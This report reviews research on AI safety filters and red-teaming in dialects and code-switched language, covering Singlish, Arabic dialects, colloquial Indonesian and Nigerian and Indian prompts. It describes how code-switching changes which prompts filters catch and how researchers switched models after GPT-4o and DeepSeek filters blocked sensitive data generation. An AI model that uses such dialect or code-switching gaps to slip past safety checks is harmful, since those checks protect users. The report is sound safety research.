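Foo and Khoo tested LionGuard and OpenAI's service on Singlish comments, with both thresholds at 0.5. LionGuard had a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.63, while OpenAI's service had a recall of 0.56 and a precision of 0.74. If 100 of 1,600 comments were unsafe, roughly the share in their data, LionGuard would find 81 of them and wrongly flag about 48 harmless comments. OpenAI's service would find 56 and wrongly flag about 20. LionGuard would therefore catch 25 more unsafe comments but raise about 28 more false alarms.

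A larger share of flags are wrong when harm is rarer, as it probably is in questions to a government chatbot. If 100 out of 10,000 messages were unsafe and both filters kept the same error rates, LionGuard would find 81 of the unsafe messages but wrongly flag about 314 harmless ones. Four out of five of its flags would then be mistakes, compared with seven out of ten for OpenAI's service.

LionGuard's higher score across all thresholds still means that, on that test, it generally offered a better trade-off between misses and false alarms. An operator could raise its threshold to block fewer harmless comments, though the filter would lose some of its extra recall. The right setting depends on what happens after a flag, since mistakenly refusing to answer a question about housing does more harm than mistakenly showing someone a helpline number.

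### How much local data can repair

Tan and colleagues found that a classifier for Singapore gained far more from local comments than from public English datasets. Its average F1 was 80.3% when trained only on Singaporean comments, 45.3% when trained only on public English datasets, and 81.5% when trained on both. Most of the test sets are Singaporean, which favours the local comments, but Singaporean text is also what the filter has to handle in use.

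Adding machine-translated training data made the filter worse in Tamil. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate the Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil to improve the filter in those languages. On the Tamil part of RabakBench, a version trained only on Singlish scored 50.9, while one also trained on the translations scored 23.1. After reading some of the translations, the researchers suspected that GPT-4o mini had softened the toxic language or misinterpreted it.

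Better-balanced training data also helped with false alarms. Kim and colleagues retrained the NSFW-T type of classifier with equal shares of standard English and the five other varieties, which removed the gap between them. They credit the balance itself more than any special training method. But GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect text, and the test prompts came from the same source. More local data may not always be enough either. The classifier that Zaghouani and colleagues trained on native speakers' prompts still did worse on Moroccan Arabic than on the other varieties.

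Singapore also had favourable conditions, because Foo and Khoo could draw on millions of public comments and the language models they used as labellers could already process some Singlish. For LionGuard 2, six people labelled a sample so that the team could choose the three models whose labels best matched the human ones. Those models then labelled the whole training set. A few competent readers were enough because they only had to check the models' labelling. In a dialect that the models process badly, people would have to do much more of the labelling themselves.

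## Is knowing the everyday variety a different skill from fluency in the standard language?

In Arabic, knowing a dialect and knowing the standard are different skills, because many people have one without the other. It is less clear how much this affects the quality of safety work. People who label Arabic text tend to agree with each other less when the text is more dialectal, but the studies that compare native speakers of a dialect with other Arabic speakers are small or hard to interpret. The best-known study of code-switching suggests that the most demanding kind of switching depends on fluency in both languages.

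### A test for separate skills

Two skills are separate if people can have either without the other and if the difference affects their work. The first condition excludes cases where one skill is a more advanced stage of the other. Anyone who can read a newspaper can read a road sign, so reading road signs is not a separate skill. The second condition excludes differences that don't matter for the job. An English speaker who knows only British spelling could still recognise a threat written in American spelling.

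Foreign learners often know the standard language but not a dialect. Bergman and Diab (2022), in *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic*, point out that people who learn Modern Standard Arabic as a second language often struggle to communicate with native speakers. Native speakers can have similar trouble with a dialect from another region. Bergman and Diab write that Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic are about as mutually intelligible as Spanish and Romanian.

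The reverse is also common. Adults who had little schooling may speak a dialect without becoming comfortable in the standard. Bergman and Diab cite World Bank figures showing that about 80% of adults in the Middle East and North Africa can read, and about 75% of women. Someone who cannot read could judge a spoken answer but could not label written text. Others can read a dialect but not the standard, such as people who read Arabizi but not the Arabic script.

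Arabic therefore meets the first condition in both directions. Languages whose standard is close to ordinary speech may not meet it, because someone who knows the standard would already know most of the everyday form.

### What linguists mean by competence

Linguists have long argued that knowing a language involves more than knowing its grammar. In *On Communicative Competence*, Hymes (1972) asked four questions about anything a person might say: whether the grammar allows it, whether people can process it, whether it suits the situation, and whether people actually say it. Formal Arabic at a market stall is correct and easy enough to understand, but it doesn't suit the situation and isn't what people actually say there.

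Canale and Swain (1980), in *Theoretical Bases of Communicative Approaches to Second Language Teaching and Testing*, divided this broader ability into three parts:

- Grammatical competence covers words, pronunciation and the rules for forming sentences.
- Sociolinguistic competence covers what is appropriate to say to whom, and how sentences fit together in a conversation or text.
- Strategic competence covers ways of coping when communication breaks down, such as rephrasing a forgotten word or asking the other person to repeat something.

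Arabic dialects have their own vocabulary and grammar, so someone who has learned only the standard lacks all three kinds of competence in Egyptian. They don't know the words, can't tell a friendly insult from a hostile one, and may not notice that they have misunderstood. An English speaker learning slang already knows the language and may need little more than the second kind, a feel for informal situations.

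The last problem matters a good deal in labelling because some words and phrases have different meanings in different dialects. Bergman and Diab give the example of *zahri*, which means "my luck" in Tunisia and "pink" in the Levant, the region that includes Syria and Lebanon. A phrase that wishes someone good health in the Levant means "go to hell" in Morocco. Another word is a common slur in Morocco and the name of a type of singing in Yemen. A Moroccan labeller who sees that word in a Yemeni post will take it for the slur and have no reason to ask for help.

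Canale and Swain proposed their scheme for teaching and testing second languages, and it doesn't show that the three parts develop independently. It is useful here mainly for describing what a test of the standard language leaves out. Bergman and Diab note that many off-the-shelf Arabic proficiency tests cover only Modern Standard Arabic, and they advise using these tests only as a supplement.

### Is code-switching a skill of its own?

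The evidence on code-switching comes mainly from speech. In *Sometimes I'll Start a Sentence in Spanish y Termino en Español* (1980), Poplack analysed 1,835 switches in recordings of 20 Puerto Rican residents of a New York neighbourhood where people routinely used both Spanish and English. The speakers ranged from fluent bilinguals to people much stronger in one language.

Poplack expected the less fluent speakers either to make grammatical mistakes when they switched or to avoid the difficult switches, and found that they avoided them. The fluent bilinguals often changed language within a sentence, at points where the word order fitted both languages. The less fluent speakers tended to switch between sentences or to add a short set phrase from the other language, which requires little knowledge of its grammar. Hardly any switches by either group broke the rules of either language.

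The result counts against the idea that people mix languages because they speak one of them badly. If switching within a sentence depends on command of both grammars, people will rarely be able to do it without being fluent in both languages, so the skill fails half of the separation test.

Poplack's study cannot show whether people can be fluent in both languages and still be poor at mixing them, because all 20 speakers lived in a community where mixing was normal. A person who learned Hindi at home and English at an expensive school might speak both perfectly and still write Hinglish that sounds wrong to people who use it every day. Proficiency in both languages is not enough for language models, since Sheth and colleagues report that large multilingual models often do worse on mixed text than smaller models trained specifically on it. This is only a hint about human bilinguals, because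 models learn differently from people.

A safety team looking for someone to test Hinglish should therefore require good Hindi and good English, and also check that the person mixes them in daily life.

### Do labellers agree less when text is more dialectal?

The second condition of the test is about people's work, and most of the evidence comes from data labelling. Researchers who build Arabic datasets often assign each text at random to several native speakers, regardless of dialect. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater, 2024) examines whether this causes problems.

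The researchers collected 15 Arabic datasets labelled for features such as offensive language, sarcasm or the writer's attitude. A program scored how far each text departed from Modern Standard Arabic, from 0 for fully standard to 1 for strongly dialectal. The researchers grouped the texts into ten bands by score and, for each band, calculated how often all of a text's labellers had chosen the same label.

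In the three datasets that asked labellers to identify the dialect, agreement was higher on strongly dialectal text, presumably because it contains more clues. Eight of the other 12 showed a strong fall in agreement as text became more dialectal. According to the paper's abstract, 11 of the 15 datasets support the hypothesis that dialectal text is harder to label. That total seems to include the three in which agreement rose, so eight of 12 is the better summary.

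The eight results are also less independent than they look. The 15 datasets come from only nine collections of text, some of which have separate labels for several tasks, and the eight where agreement fell come from five collections. The most relevant task for safety work is detecting offensive language, and agreement fell in only one of the three datasets for it, a set of about 15,000 YouTube comments labelled by an Iraqi, an Egyptian and a Libyan.

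Keleg and colleagues suggest that offensive language may be different because labellers can agree that a comment is offensive after recognising one insult, even if they don't understand the rest. One Moroccan comment in the YouTube set contains the standard Arabic for "you insect", and all three labellers called it hate speech. To agree that a comment is harmless, labellers have to understand all of it. Across the tasks, agreement fell most consistently for texts whose majority label was "not offensive", "not sarcastic" or "neutral". If this explanation is right, labellers who don't know a dialect will be less reliable at recognising harmless messages than obvious abuse.

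The study doesn't show directly that unfamiliar dialects caused the disagreement, because for most of the datasets Keleg and colleagues didn't know which dialects the labellers spoke. People also tend to use the standard for formal statements and dialect for personal remarks, and personal remarks may be harder to classify in any language. In a controlled test, people who speak the dialect and people who don't would label the same texts.

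Still, they sensibly recommend sending texts close to standard Arabic to any Arabic-speaking labeller, and strongly dialectal texts to native speakers of that dialect. This saves scarce dialect speakers for the texts that need them. In four of the nine collections, between 57% and 63% of the texts were close to standard Arabic. Strongly dialectal texts are also the easiest to assign, since software identifies their dialect more accurately.

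When "standard" was one of the possible labels, people agreed least about the dialect of texts in the middle of the scale, so a program would probably assign more of these texts to the wrong group. The saving would also be small for a safety test whose prompts are deliberately written in dialect.

### Do native speakers of a dialect label it better?

Bergman and Diab compared how two groups labelled Facebook posts from ten Arab countries, using a sample of about 3,000 from each. People living in Morocco had already labelled the posts from all ten countries. Experts from each country, chosen for their command of its dialect and knowledge of local affairs, then judged whether its posts were hateful and should be deleted, or were harmless. Most of the posts from each country were in the local dialect, although standard Arabic made up 31% of the Saudi posts and 27% of the Algerian ones.

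The labellers in Morocco matched the experts best on Moroccan posts, agreeing on 87% of them. Bergman and Diab take this to confirm that people label their own variety more accurately. But the Moroccan experts also agreed with each other most, at 92%, while agreement among the Egyptian experts was only 64%. When experts disagree on about a third of the posts, even a labeller with perfect Egyptian would find it hard to match them 87% of the time. So part of the Moroccan advantage may come from the posts being easier to judge.

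The other main result is harder to explain in this way. Bergman and Diab used a statistical model to estimate how hateful a post had to seem before the labellers in Morocco would delete it. The labellers were more lenient towards Moroccan posts than towards posts from any other country except Saudi Arabia. Bergman and Diab suggest that the labellers may have recognised jokes and idioms in Moroccan posts but taken those in other posts literally, or that they may have given people like themselves the benefit of the doubt. Only the first explanation involves language skill. Either way, a company that used Moroccan reviewers for the whole region would probably delete too many harmless posts from other countries.

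Native speakers had much less of an advantage in a test of sarcasm. Abu Farha and Magdy, in *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation* (2022), used 1,400 short texts whose writers had themselves stated the dialect and whether they meant to be sarcastic, so neither group of labellers had to be treated as correct. Twenty-two native Arabic speakers labelled the texts, with five labels per text. The table shows each group's F1 score for detecting sarcastic texts, where 1 is perfect.

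| Labellers' own dialect | Egyptian texts | Levantine texts | Gulf texts | Maghrebi texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian (11 people) | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Levantine (6 people) | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Gulf (1 person) | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Maghrebi (4 people) | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Share of texts that were sarcastic | 25% | 13% | 6% | 39% |

Abu Farha and Magdy conclude that labellers generally did better on their own dialect or one they knew. F1 scores across a row are hard to compare, though, because a high F1 is easier to get when sarcasm is common. The Maghrebi labellers scored 0.74 on Maghrebi texts and only 0.22 on Gulf ones, which seems to support the conclusion, but a person who called every text sarcastic would score 0.56 on the Maghrebi texts and 0.11 on the Gulf ones without understanding any of them.

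Comparing the groups within each column is fairer, because everyone there labelled the same kind of text. Native speakers were not clearly the best group in any column. Levantine labellers did slightly better than Egyptians on Egyptian texts and equalled the Maghrebi labellers on Maghrebi texts. The Egyptian and Maghrebi labellers did badly on Gulf texts, which suggests that distance between dialects matters, but only ten of those texts were sarcastic. There were six Levantine labellers, four Maghrebi labellers and one Gulf labeller, so the results may depend more on who took part than on which dialect they spoke.

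The labelling studies moderately support the second condition. Dialect seems to make labelling harder, and outsiders seem to judge posts more harshly. But none of the studies tested the labellers' command of standard Arabic, so they don't show how much a dialect test would reveal that a test of standard Arabic would miss.

### What happened when companies moderated Arabic as one language

Social media companies have faced the same question on a much larger scale. In September 2022, the consultancy BSR published a review, commissioned by Meta, of how the company had handled posts during the May 2021 violence in Israel and Palestine. It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content, relative to the number of speakers of each language.

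BSR named two possible causes that involve dialect. Posts may not have reached reviewers who understood the dialect, and Meta's automated classifiers may have made more errors on Palestinian Arabic. The two are connected because the classifiers learned from reviewers' decisions, including any mistaken ones.

Keleg and colleagues have since cited BSR for the claim that sending dialectal posts to speakers of other dialects "has been shown to contribute" to unjust moderation. BSR was more cautious, and asked Meta to investigate the mismatch as a possible cause. It also described other problems. The number of cases rose as much as tenfold on the busiest days, when Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers. A contractor's employee added a hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque to a block list, after taking it from a list of terms that included an armed group with a similar name. Better knowledge of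 dialect would not have prevented that mistake, because the mosque's name is the same in every form of Arabic.

BSR recommended that Meta continue developing ways to send Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect or region. In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) reported that in November 2024 it had launched a system that detects a post's dialect and prioritises the post for the moderators most likely to understand it. An internal assessment had led the company to conclude that this would make moderation of the most serious content more precise. Meta's decision suggests that it considered the differences between dialects important enough to justify the system. The company expects fewer errors, but the update gives no error rates from before or after the change, so we can't tell how much the matching helped.

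The problem extends beyond Meta. Elswah (2024) studied several companies for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation in Washington. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* draws on interviews with moderators, company representatives and digital rights advocates, and on focus groups. Maghrebi Arabic is the group of North African dialects that includes Moroccan, Algerian and Tunisian, and has an estimated 100 million speakers.

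In *New CDT research report*, Thakur, who directs CDT's research, says the study found that automated moderation of these dialects was less accurate because the teams building it lacked diversity and the training data was inadequate. Users had also learned to disguise words to get past the software because they suspected political censorship. Interviews are a good way to find where a system fails, but they cannot measure how many errors a reviewer who knew the dialect would have avoided.

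### Don't educated native speakers have both skills?

One could object that the distinction hardly matters for hiring. An educated Egyptian learned Egyptian Arabic at home and the standard at school, so a safety team that hires one gets both skills, and most applicants for such a job will have been to university. On this view, the foreign learner and the person without schooling show that someone can have one skill without the other, but neither is likely to be doing the work.

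The objection is largely right about a person's own dialect. Hiring one person for standard Arabic and another for Egyptian would be wasteful, since most educated Egyptians know both. But an Egyptian with excellent standard Arabic may understand little Moroccan. Bergman and Diab call it a common misconception that someone who speaks one dialect can accurately label the others. A team that records only "Arabic: native" can't know which dialects it can test.

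It is therefore often more useful to plan by variety than by language. How finely to divide a language depends on the language and the task. BSR observes that Hebrew is more standardised and that most of its speakers live in Israel, so a Hebrew reviewer will usually understand both the wording and the context. For Arabic, Bergman and Diab recommend dividing work into at least six regional groups: Iraqi, Levantine, Maghrebi, Gulf, Yemeni and Egyptian. They add that even these may be too broad, since Moroccans and Tunisians often cannot follow Algerian, partly because it has absorbed so many words from the country's politics.

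A team can't keep dividing the work among speakers of ever narrower varieties, and it doesn't always need to. The Syrian team that worked for Zaghouani and colleagues wrote the Palestinian prompts as well as the Syrian ones, which is reasonable for neighbouring dialects, though a Palestinian might notice phrases that sound Syrian. The Levantine labellers' success with Maghrebi sarcasm is a reason not to assume that only native speakers can do the work. When a team cannot afford good labellers for every variety, Bergman and Diab advise it to cover fewer varieties and label them well.

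### Understanding, writing and judging

Testing a model in a dialect involves at least three tasks: writing requests that sound natural, understanding the requests and answers, and deciding whether each answer is harmful. A person may be able to do one of these and not the others.

Many Arabic speakers understand Egyptian without speaking it, because Egypt dominates Arabic-language film and television. In Abu Farha and Magdy's study, 21 of the 22 labellers said they knew Egyptian, though only 11 had grown up with it. The others detected Egyptian sarcasm about as well as the Egyptians did. None of them had to write in Egyptian, and someone who has only listened to Egyptian may write sentences that no Egyptian would type. Bergman and Diab warn that people overestimate this passive knowledge, and that those who rely on it can miss local expressions.

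Self-reports and the ability to name a dialect are both poor guides to how well someone can judge text written in it. Maghrebi labellers who said they didn't know Levantine detected sarcasm in it better than those who said they did (0.41 compared with 0.29). Levantine labellers identified only 42% of Maghrebi texts as Maghrebi, but recognised sarcasm nearly as well when they had the dialect wrong (0.72) as when they had it right (0.76). Egyptian labellers recognised 88% of Egyptian texts, but this overstates how well they could identify the dialect, because they also called 54% of the standard Arabic texts Egyptian. These figures involve few people and few sarcastic texts, but they are a reason to test candidates on the actual task instead of asking which dialects they know.

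Understanding a text perfectly isn't enough to judge whether it is harmful. The Egyptian experts in Bergman and Diab's study had no difficulty with the language but still often disagreed about which posts to delete. To allow for this, Zaghouani and colleagues gave candidates a qualification task that tested both their fluency and their ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Even the people they selected agreed much less about whether a prompt counted as harassment (a kappa of 0.72) than about its dialect. Judging harm depends partly on a clear definition of it and partly on knowing the culture.

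Someone grading a model's answers may need the standard language more than the dialect. The Arabic-centred models in SalamahBench almost always answered dialect requests in Modern Standard Arabic. A grader of Moroccan requests, for example, would therefore need Moroccan Arabic to understand the request and standard Arabic to understand the reply. A Moroccan who never learned the standard well could write excellent test requests but be unable to grade the replies.

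Some work on dialects requires expertise more than native command. *A Parallel Multi-Dialect Arabic Dependency Treebank* (2026) marks the grammatical structure of sentences in five Arabic varieties. Its three annotators were a Sudanese speaker and two Palestinian speakers, so they must have worked on at least three varieties that none of them grew up with. They had decades of experience, translations of every sentence into English and standard Arabic, and native speakers to consult. A safety team could use the same arrangement to grade answers to a fixed set of translated prompts. It would help much less with writing new prompts, because a translation helps people understand a sentence but not judge whether anyone would say it.

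## Is it different from knowing the culture?

For most test requests, fluency in an everyday variety of a language and knowledge of the culture are different skills. They are hard to separate when a word has a harmful meaning only for the people who use it. In an Indonesian test, colloquial wording made nine of ten models slightly less safe even on harms that have little to do with Indonesia, so everyday language can make models less safe on its own. Slurs, irony and coded terms are the best argument for treating the two skills as one, but nobody seems to have run a comparable test on them.

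### Four kinds of test request

The wording of a test request can be standard or everyday. The harm it might lead to can be general, so that people almost anywhere would recognise it, or local, so that only someone who knows the culture would. Banerjee and colleagues make a similar distinction between content that is unsafe everywhere, such as openly violent speech, and content that is unsafe because of regional norms. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) also gives separate results for its filter's general safety performance and its detection of regionally sensitive content.

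Requests fall into four kinds, according to their wording and their harm. The weight-loss example in the table comes from *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025), a safety test for Indonesian. The others come from *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), a study in which students in Ghana, Nigeria and India looked for failures in image generators.

| Wording | Harm | Mild example | What the tester must know |
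|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | General | A question in formal Indonesian about losing 9 kg in a week without eating | Standard Indonesian |
| Everyday | General | A request for girls "eating up" their outfits, slang for looking great, which the model takes literally | The slang |
| Standard | Local | A request in plain English for Ga fishermen in Ghana at work on a Tuesday, which is taboo | The custom |
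| Everyday | Local | A request in Nigerian Pidgin that produces a picture of a cat's eye, which some Nigerians link to witchcraft | Pidgin and the belief |

A tester who didn't know the slang might assume the user wanted the strange picture. Knowing local customs would not help. In the fishermen example, any English speaker could write the request, but most would see nothing wrong with the picture.

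### Does the harm survive translation?

The Pidgin example requires both skills, but two people could share the work. A Pidgin speaker could explain the request in English, and someone who knows the belief about cats could judge the picture. The same is true of another prompt Rastogi and colleagues collected, for a picture of a man serving raw pork in a *masjid*. Replacing *masjid* with "mosque" makes the request clear to more people but no less offensive.

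Coded terms are different because translating them takes as much knowledge of the culture as of the dialect. In Singapore, CECA is the name of a trade agreement but is also used as a slur, and a translator who writes out the agreement's full name removes the insult. To translate the word properly, the translator must already know who uses it as a slur and in what kind of sentence. Euphemism and irony cause the same difficulty because their literal meaning is harmless.

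Some misleading phrases, however, can be understood by knowing only the dialect. One Levantine wish for good health means "go to hell" in Morocco, and once a Moroccan has translated it, anyone can see that it is hostile.

A team could therefore have a speaker of the variety translate each request into plain standard language, then ask someone who knows the culture but not the variety whether the translation is still harmful. If it is, different people can supply the two skills. If not, one person needs both to assess the request.

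### Formal and colloquial Indonesian

Azmi and colleagues first collected 2,514 requests in formal Indonesian. Of these, 1,472 were general requests translated from English safety tests. A native speaker corrected the translations and adapted them to Indonesia, for example by changing pounds to kilograms and American names to Javanese ones. The other 1,042 concern local subjects such as religion, ethnic customs, separatism and the supernatural. The researchers wrote 321 of these by hand, used the language model QwQ-32B to generate more, and checked the results. They had considered using GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, but those models' safety filters blocked the sensitive content.

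They then put each of 500 requests (377 general and 123 local) into colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages: Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. GPT-4o drafted the colloquial versions, Google Translate drafted the regional ones, and native speakers edited both. Ten models answered the Indonesian requests, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

The formal and colloquial versions ask for the same thing, so a difference in the answers should come from the wording. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for the ten models combined, with and without Sailor2, a model for South-East Asian languages that behaved differently from the rest.

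| Requests | Formal | Colloquial |
|---|---|---|
| General harm, ten models | 11.6 | 12.2 |
| Local harm, ten models | 20.9 | 24.0 |
| General harm, without Sailor2 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| Local harm, without Sailor2 | 18.1 | 21.9 |

On general harms, nine of the ten models gave more unsafe answers to colloquial requests, though two of them gave only one more. Sailor2 gave 33 fewer, which offsets over half of the others' combined increase. The general requests are the best evidence that wording alone has an effect, because seeing what is wrong with them takes little knowledge of Indonesia. They still have some local content, because the researchers replaced some foreign groups with Indonesian ones when adapting them. For example, a question about Africans became one about Papuans.

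Local harms rose by 3.1 percentage points and general harms by 0.6, but this is weak evidence that colloquial wording is especially dangerous when the subject is local. Without Sailor2, both rates rose by about a fifth, so the larger rise in points mostly reflects a higher starting rate. Misinformation, which counts as a general harm, also rose more than local harms did, from 31.1% to 36.3%, while the other general harms together hardly changed.

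The questions that Azmi and colleagues gave the judge, GPT-4o, may explain this pattern. For misinformation and several local subjects, it had to decide whether an answer contained false or unproven claims. Colloquial wording may simply make models less careful about facts. This is a guess, and checking it would require separate results for each local subject.

The judge's questions also make it risky to compare general and local harms directly. An answer about the supernatural counts as unsafe if it doesn't explain that a claim is scientifically unproven, and most general requests have no equivalent rule. So the higher rates of unsafe answers for local harms don't show that the models have less knowledge of Indonesia than of other subjects.

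Training on Indonesian text did not prevent a rise in unsafe answers to colloquial requests. SahabatAI, a model tuned for Indonesian, had the largest overall rise, from 68 unsafe answers in formal Indonesian to 99 in colloquial. It answered 50 requests unsafely only in colloquial wording and 19 only in formal wording. GPT-4o gave 46 unsafe answers in formal Indonesian and 50 in colloquial, and its count for local harms stayed at 13, though it was judging its own answers.

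### Regional languages and training across varieties

Some models' answers changed much more when the request was in a regional language. The table compares the percentage of unsafe answers in formal Indonesian and in Sundanese.

| Model and harm | Formal Indonesian | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|
| SahabatAI, general | 9.8 | 28.4 |
| SahabatAI, local | 25.2 | 54.5 |
| SEA-LION, general | 9.5 | 22.0 |
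| SEA-LION, local | 15.4 | 37.4 |

General harms rose proportionally more than local ones for SahabatAI and about as much for SEA-LION. They should have changed much less than local harms if the models had failed mainly because they didn't know the culture. A tester who spoke Sundanese could have found many of these failures without expertise in local customs. The exact rates for Sundanese are less certain than those for Indonesian, because the researchers checked the judge against people only on formal and colloquial Indonesian.

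Azmi and colleagues also trained Sailor2 on 2,014 requests in formal Indonesian, paired with safe answers. Its unsafe answers on local harms fell from 57 to 11 in formal Indonesian, from 53 to 5 in colloquial Indonesian, from 60 to 15 in Javanese and from 54 to 15 in Sundanese. Much of what the model learned about local harms in formal Indonesian seems to have carried over to the other three. But the training and test requests came from the same collection, and the researchers didn't test whether the trained model also refused harmless questions, so it may simply have become more cautious about these subjects.

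Two studies of Indian languages also keep the local content fixed while changing the language, but they add little here. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, put culturally grounded prompts about subjects such as caste and religion into 12 languages and found only 12.8% agreement across languages. If agreement means that all 12 versions got the same result, small differences between languages could produce a figure that low. *Safety Alignment Illusion* is inconclusive because its averages show less stereotyping in Hinglish than in English, while its paired significance tests show the reverse. Neither study compares local harms with general ones.

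### What people write when they can choose the language

Translated requests can't show which forms people would choose themselves. Rastogi and colleagues worked with universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in India. Over 12 weeks, students wrote prompts for image generators and submitted the images they considered harmful. The resulting collection, PLACES, has 26,139 prompts paired with images. Students could write in whatever languages they preferred, and one in Kano asked for "some group of dabbobi" on a ranch, using the Hausa word for animals.

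About 20% of the prompts in PLACES switched language within a sentence, compared with 42.2% in Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier open online contest with mostly North American participants. It would be surprising if people in Kano and Mangalore mixed languages half as often as the contest's participants. One person wrote much of the contest's most distinctive material, which could distort its share. The researchers also used software to identify the languages. Japanese was among the languages it found most often in PLACES, even after the researchers had removed implausible ones such as Greek and Russian, so it probably misidentified some names and local words.

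PLACES may also underestimate how often these students mix languages in everyday life. The workshops and all the materials were in English, which the researchers say may have led participants to use more English than they otherwise would.

Students labelled each submission with the type of harm and the attack mode (the method they used to make the model fail). Rastogi and colleagues compare these labels by language, but not between prompts with and without code-switching. In prompts containing Hausa or Yoruba, the most common attack mode was using sensitive terms, and the harm was often hate or harassment aimed at an ethnic group. Many prompts in English, Hindi and Kannada had no attack mode, meaning that an ordinary request was enough.

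These differences may have more to do with place than with language. The Nigerian prompts as a whole show the same pattern as those in Hausa and Yoruba. The universities also recruited and rewarded students differently, and the Nigerian and Ghanaian ones paid per prompt. Separating language from place would require comparing Hausa and English prompts written by the same students.

The researchers also looked for cultural references, such as a local dish, a ritual or the name of an ethnic group. They found at least one in 58% of PLACES prompts and 74% of the contest's. They don't report how many code-switched prompts contained a cultural reference, but even if all of them did, 38% of all prompts would still have had one without switching language within a sentence. So at least about two thirds of the prompts with cultural references didn't use code-switching, though some of these may have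 been entirely in a local language. The definition of a reference is also broad. It includes naming a city or mentioning "African people", neither of which requires much local knowledge.

The students' written comments are better evidence about local harms. Students objected to pictures of people wearing sandals in a temple, a man waving with his left hand, and an Indian child greeting elders with a handshake instead of touching their feet. The published prompts behind these pictures are in English, so people can test for local harms without using an everyday language variety. But the researchers left the Nigerian students' comments out of this analysis because there were too few. The Pidgin example with the cat's eye came from a workshop discussion, not from the comments.

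### Does code-switching hide local harms from filters?

Rastogi and colleagues also translated the code-switched prompts into English and ran both versions through two filters, Google's ShieldGemma and Jigsaw's Perspective. The table shows the percentage of prompts with each result.

| Result | ShieldGemma | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both versions | 92.97 | 74.10 |
| Flagged only in English | 2.13 | 5.27 |
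| Flagged only in the mixed version | 1.57 | 4.97 |
| Flagged in both versions | 3.33 | 15.66 |

Code-switching changed which prompts the filters caught much more than how many they caught. The paper reports that 39% of the prompts ShieldGemma flagged in English passed when they were code-switched, while 32% of those it flagged in code-switched form passed in English. The overall share it flagged was almost the same, at 5.5% in English and 4.9% when code-switched. For Perspective, the shares were 20.9% and 20.6%.

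For example, one filter result changed from safe to unsafe when *masjid* became "mosque", presumably because the filter recognised the English word. Another changed from unsafe to safe when the Hausa word *igiya* became "rope". A Hausa speaker would need no special knowledge of local customs to know that the request for a man holding a rope was harmless, but judging the pork request also requires knowing why it is offensive.

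### Is it artificial to separate them?

One position is that people who know a dialect usually know the culture too, because they learn its words along with the jokes, insults and taboos of its speakers. A team that recruits someone from Kano for their Hausa will usually get knowledge of Kano too, so listing two skills may only complicate the search. The gains GovTech's LionGuard made from local comments fit this view, because those comments contained both Singlish wording and local targets.

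The choice of variety can also have a social meaning. Javanese has several levels of politeness, and speakers choose between them according to whom they are addressing. Using too familiar a level with an elder can be insulting even if the English translation would be polite. Aji and Cohn (2025) found in *LORAXBENCH* that changing the register of a text affects how well models perform, especially with Krama, a highly polite form of Javanese that is uncommon on social media. They did not test safety, but a tester looking for disrespectful answers in Javanese would need to know both the forms and the customs for using them.

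The other position is that the distinction tells a team whom to recruit. Someone can speak a language without knowing all the customs of its speakers. One student in the PLACES study objected to a picture of a man offering tulsi leaves to an idol of Ganesh. A Christian or Muslim who grew up in the same town and speaks the same language might see nothing wrong. A migrant's child may speak a dialect fluently but miss a political reference that any resident would recognise. The two kinds of knowledge therefore pass the first part of the test for separate skills, which is that people can have either without the other.

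On this view, a team testing for general harms in Sundanese should look for good Sundanese speakers, who can live anywhere. A team testing for religious offence in India needs people from several religious communities, some of whom can work in English. Teams should save people who know both the language and the culture, and who know current usage, for testing coded terms and irony.

The second position is more useful for planning, and the Indonesian results support it moderately well. But they don't refute the first, because Azmi and colleagues made every colloquial request by rewording a formal one. The test therefore could not include harms that exist only in colloquial language. Any dataset translated from the standard form has the same gap, however carefully native speakers edit it.

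Researchers could decide between the two positions by using requests about local harms that people first wrote in an everyday variety. Speakers of that variety who grew up elsewhere could translate the requests into the standard variety, and residents who had not seen the originals could judge whether the translations still conveyed the harms. If most of the harms survived, a team could usually recruit for language and culture separately. If many disappeared, as the insult in CECA does, recruiting separately would leave a team unable to find some of the harms that matter most to local people. The prompts in PLACES would be a good starting point, though a test of chatbots would need its own collection.

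## Can language models write and judge everyday varieties in place of people?

Language models can already do much of the writing and translating, but people who use each variety still need to check the results. The better models usually keep the meaning of a sentence when they put it into Hinglish, romanised Hindi or Egyptian Arabic. They are worse at making it sound like something a person would type, and automatic scores often don't reflect the difference. Even in standard Arabic, guard models vary enormously in how well they judge answers, and there is almost no evidence on how well they do so in Arabic dialects.

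### Writing mixed-language sentences

Models can easily mix languages, but GPT-4o's output for CSRT was a ten-language mixture that nobody speaks. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a newer model, GPT-5.2, could write mixtures that speakers would accept. The model mixed each of 1,000 English trivia questions with 12 other languages, one at a time. The Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Urdu mixtures were written in both native script and Latin letters, making 16 forms.

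GPT-5.2 wrote each question four times, following a different instruction each time. One instruction allowed random switches, and another asked for natural ones. The last two also asked for natural switches but fixed the grammar to either English or the other language. Speakers of each language, nearly all native, then rated all four versions of 100 questions from 1 to 5 for naturalness and accuracy. The table shows some of the average naturalness scores.

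| Language mixed with English | Natural switching | English grammar | Other language's grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Devanagari | 4.76 | 4.38 | 4.93 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.54 |
| Bengali, native script | 4.07 | 2.85 | 4.58 |
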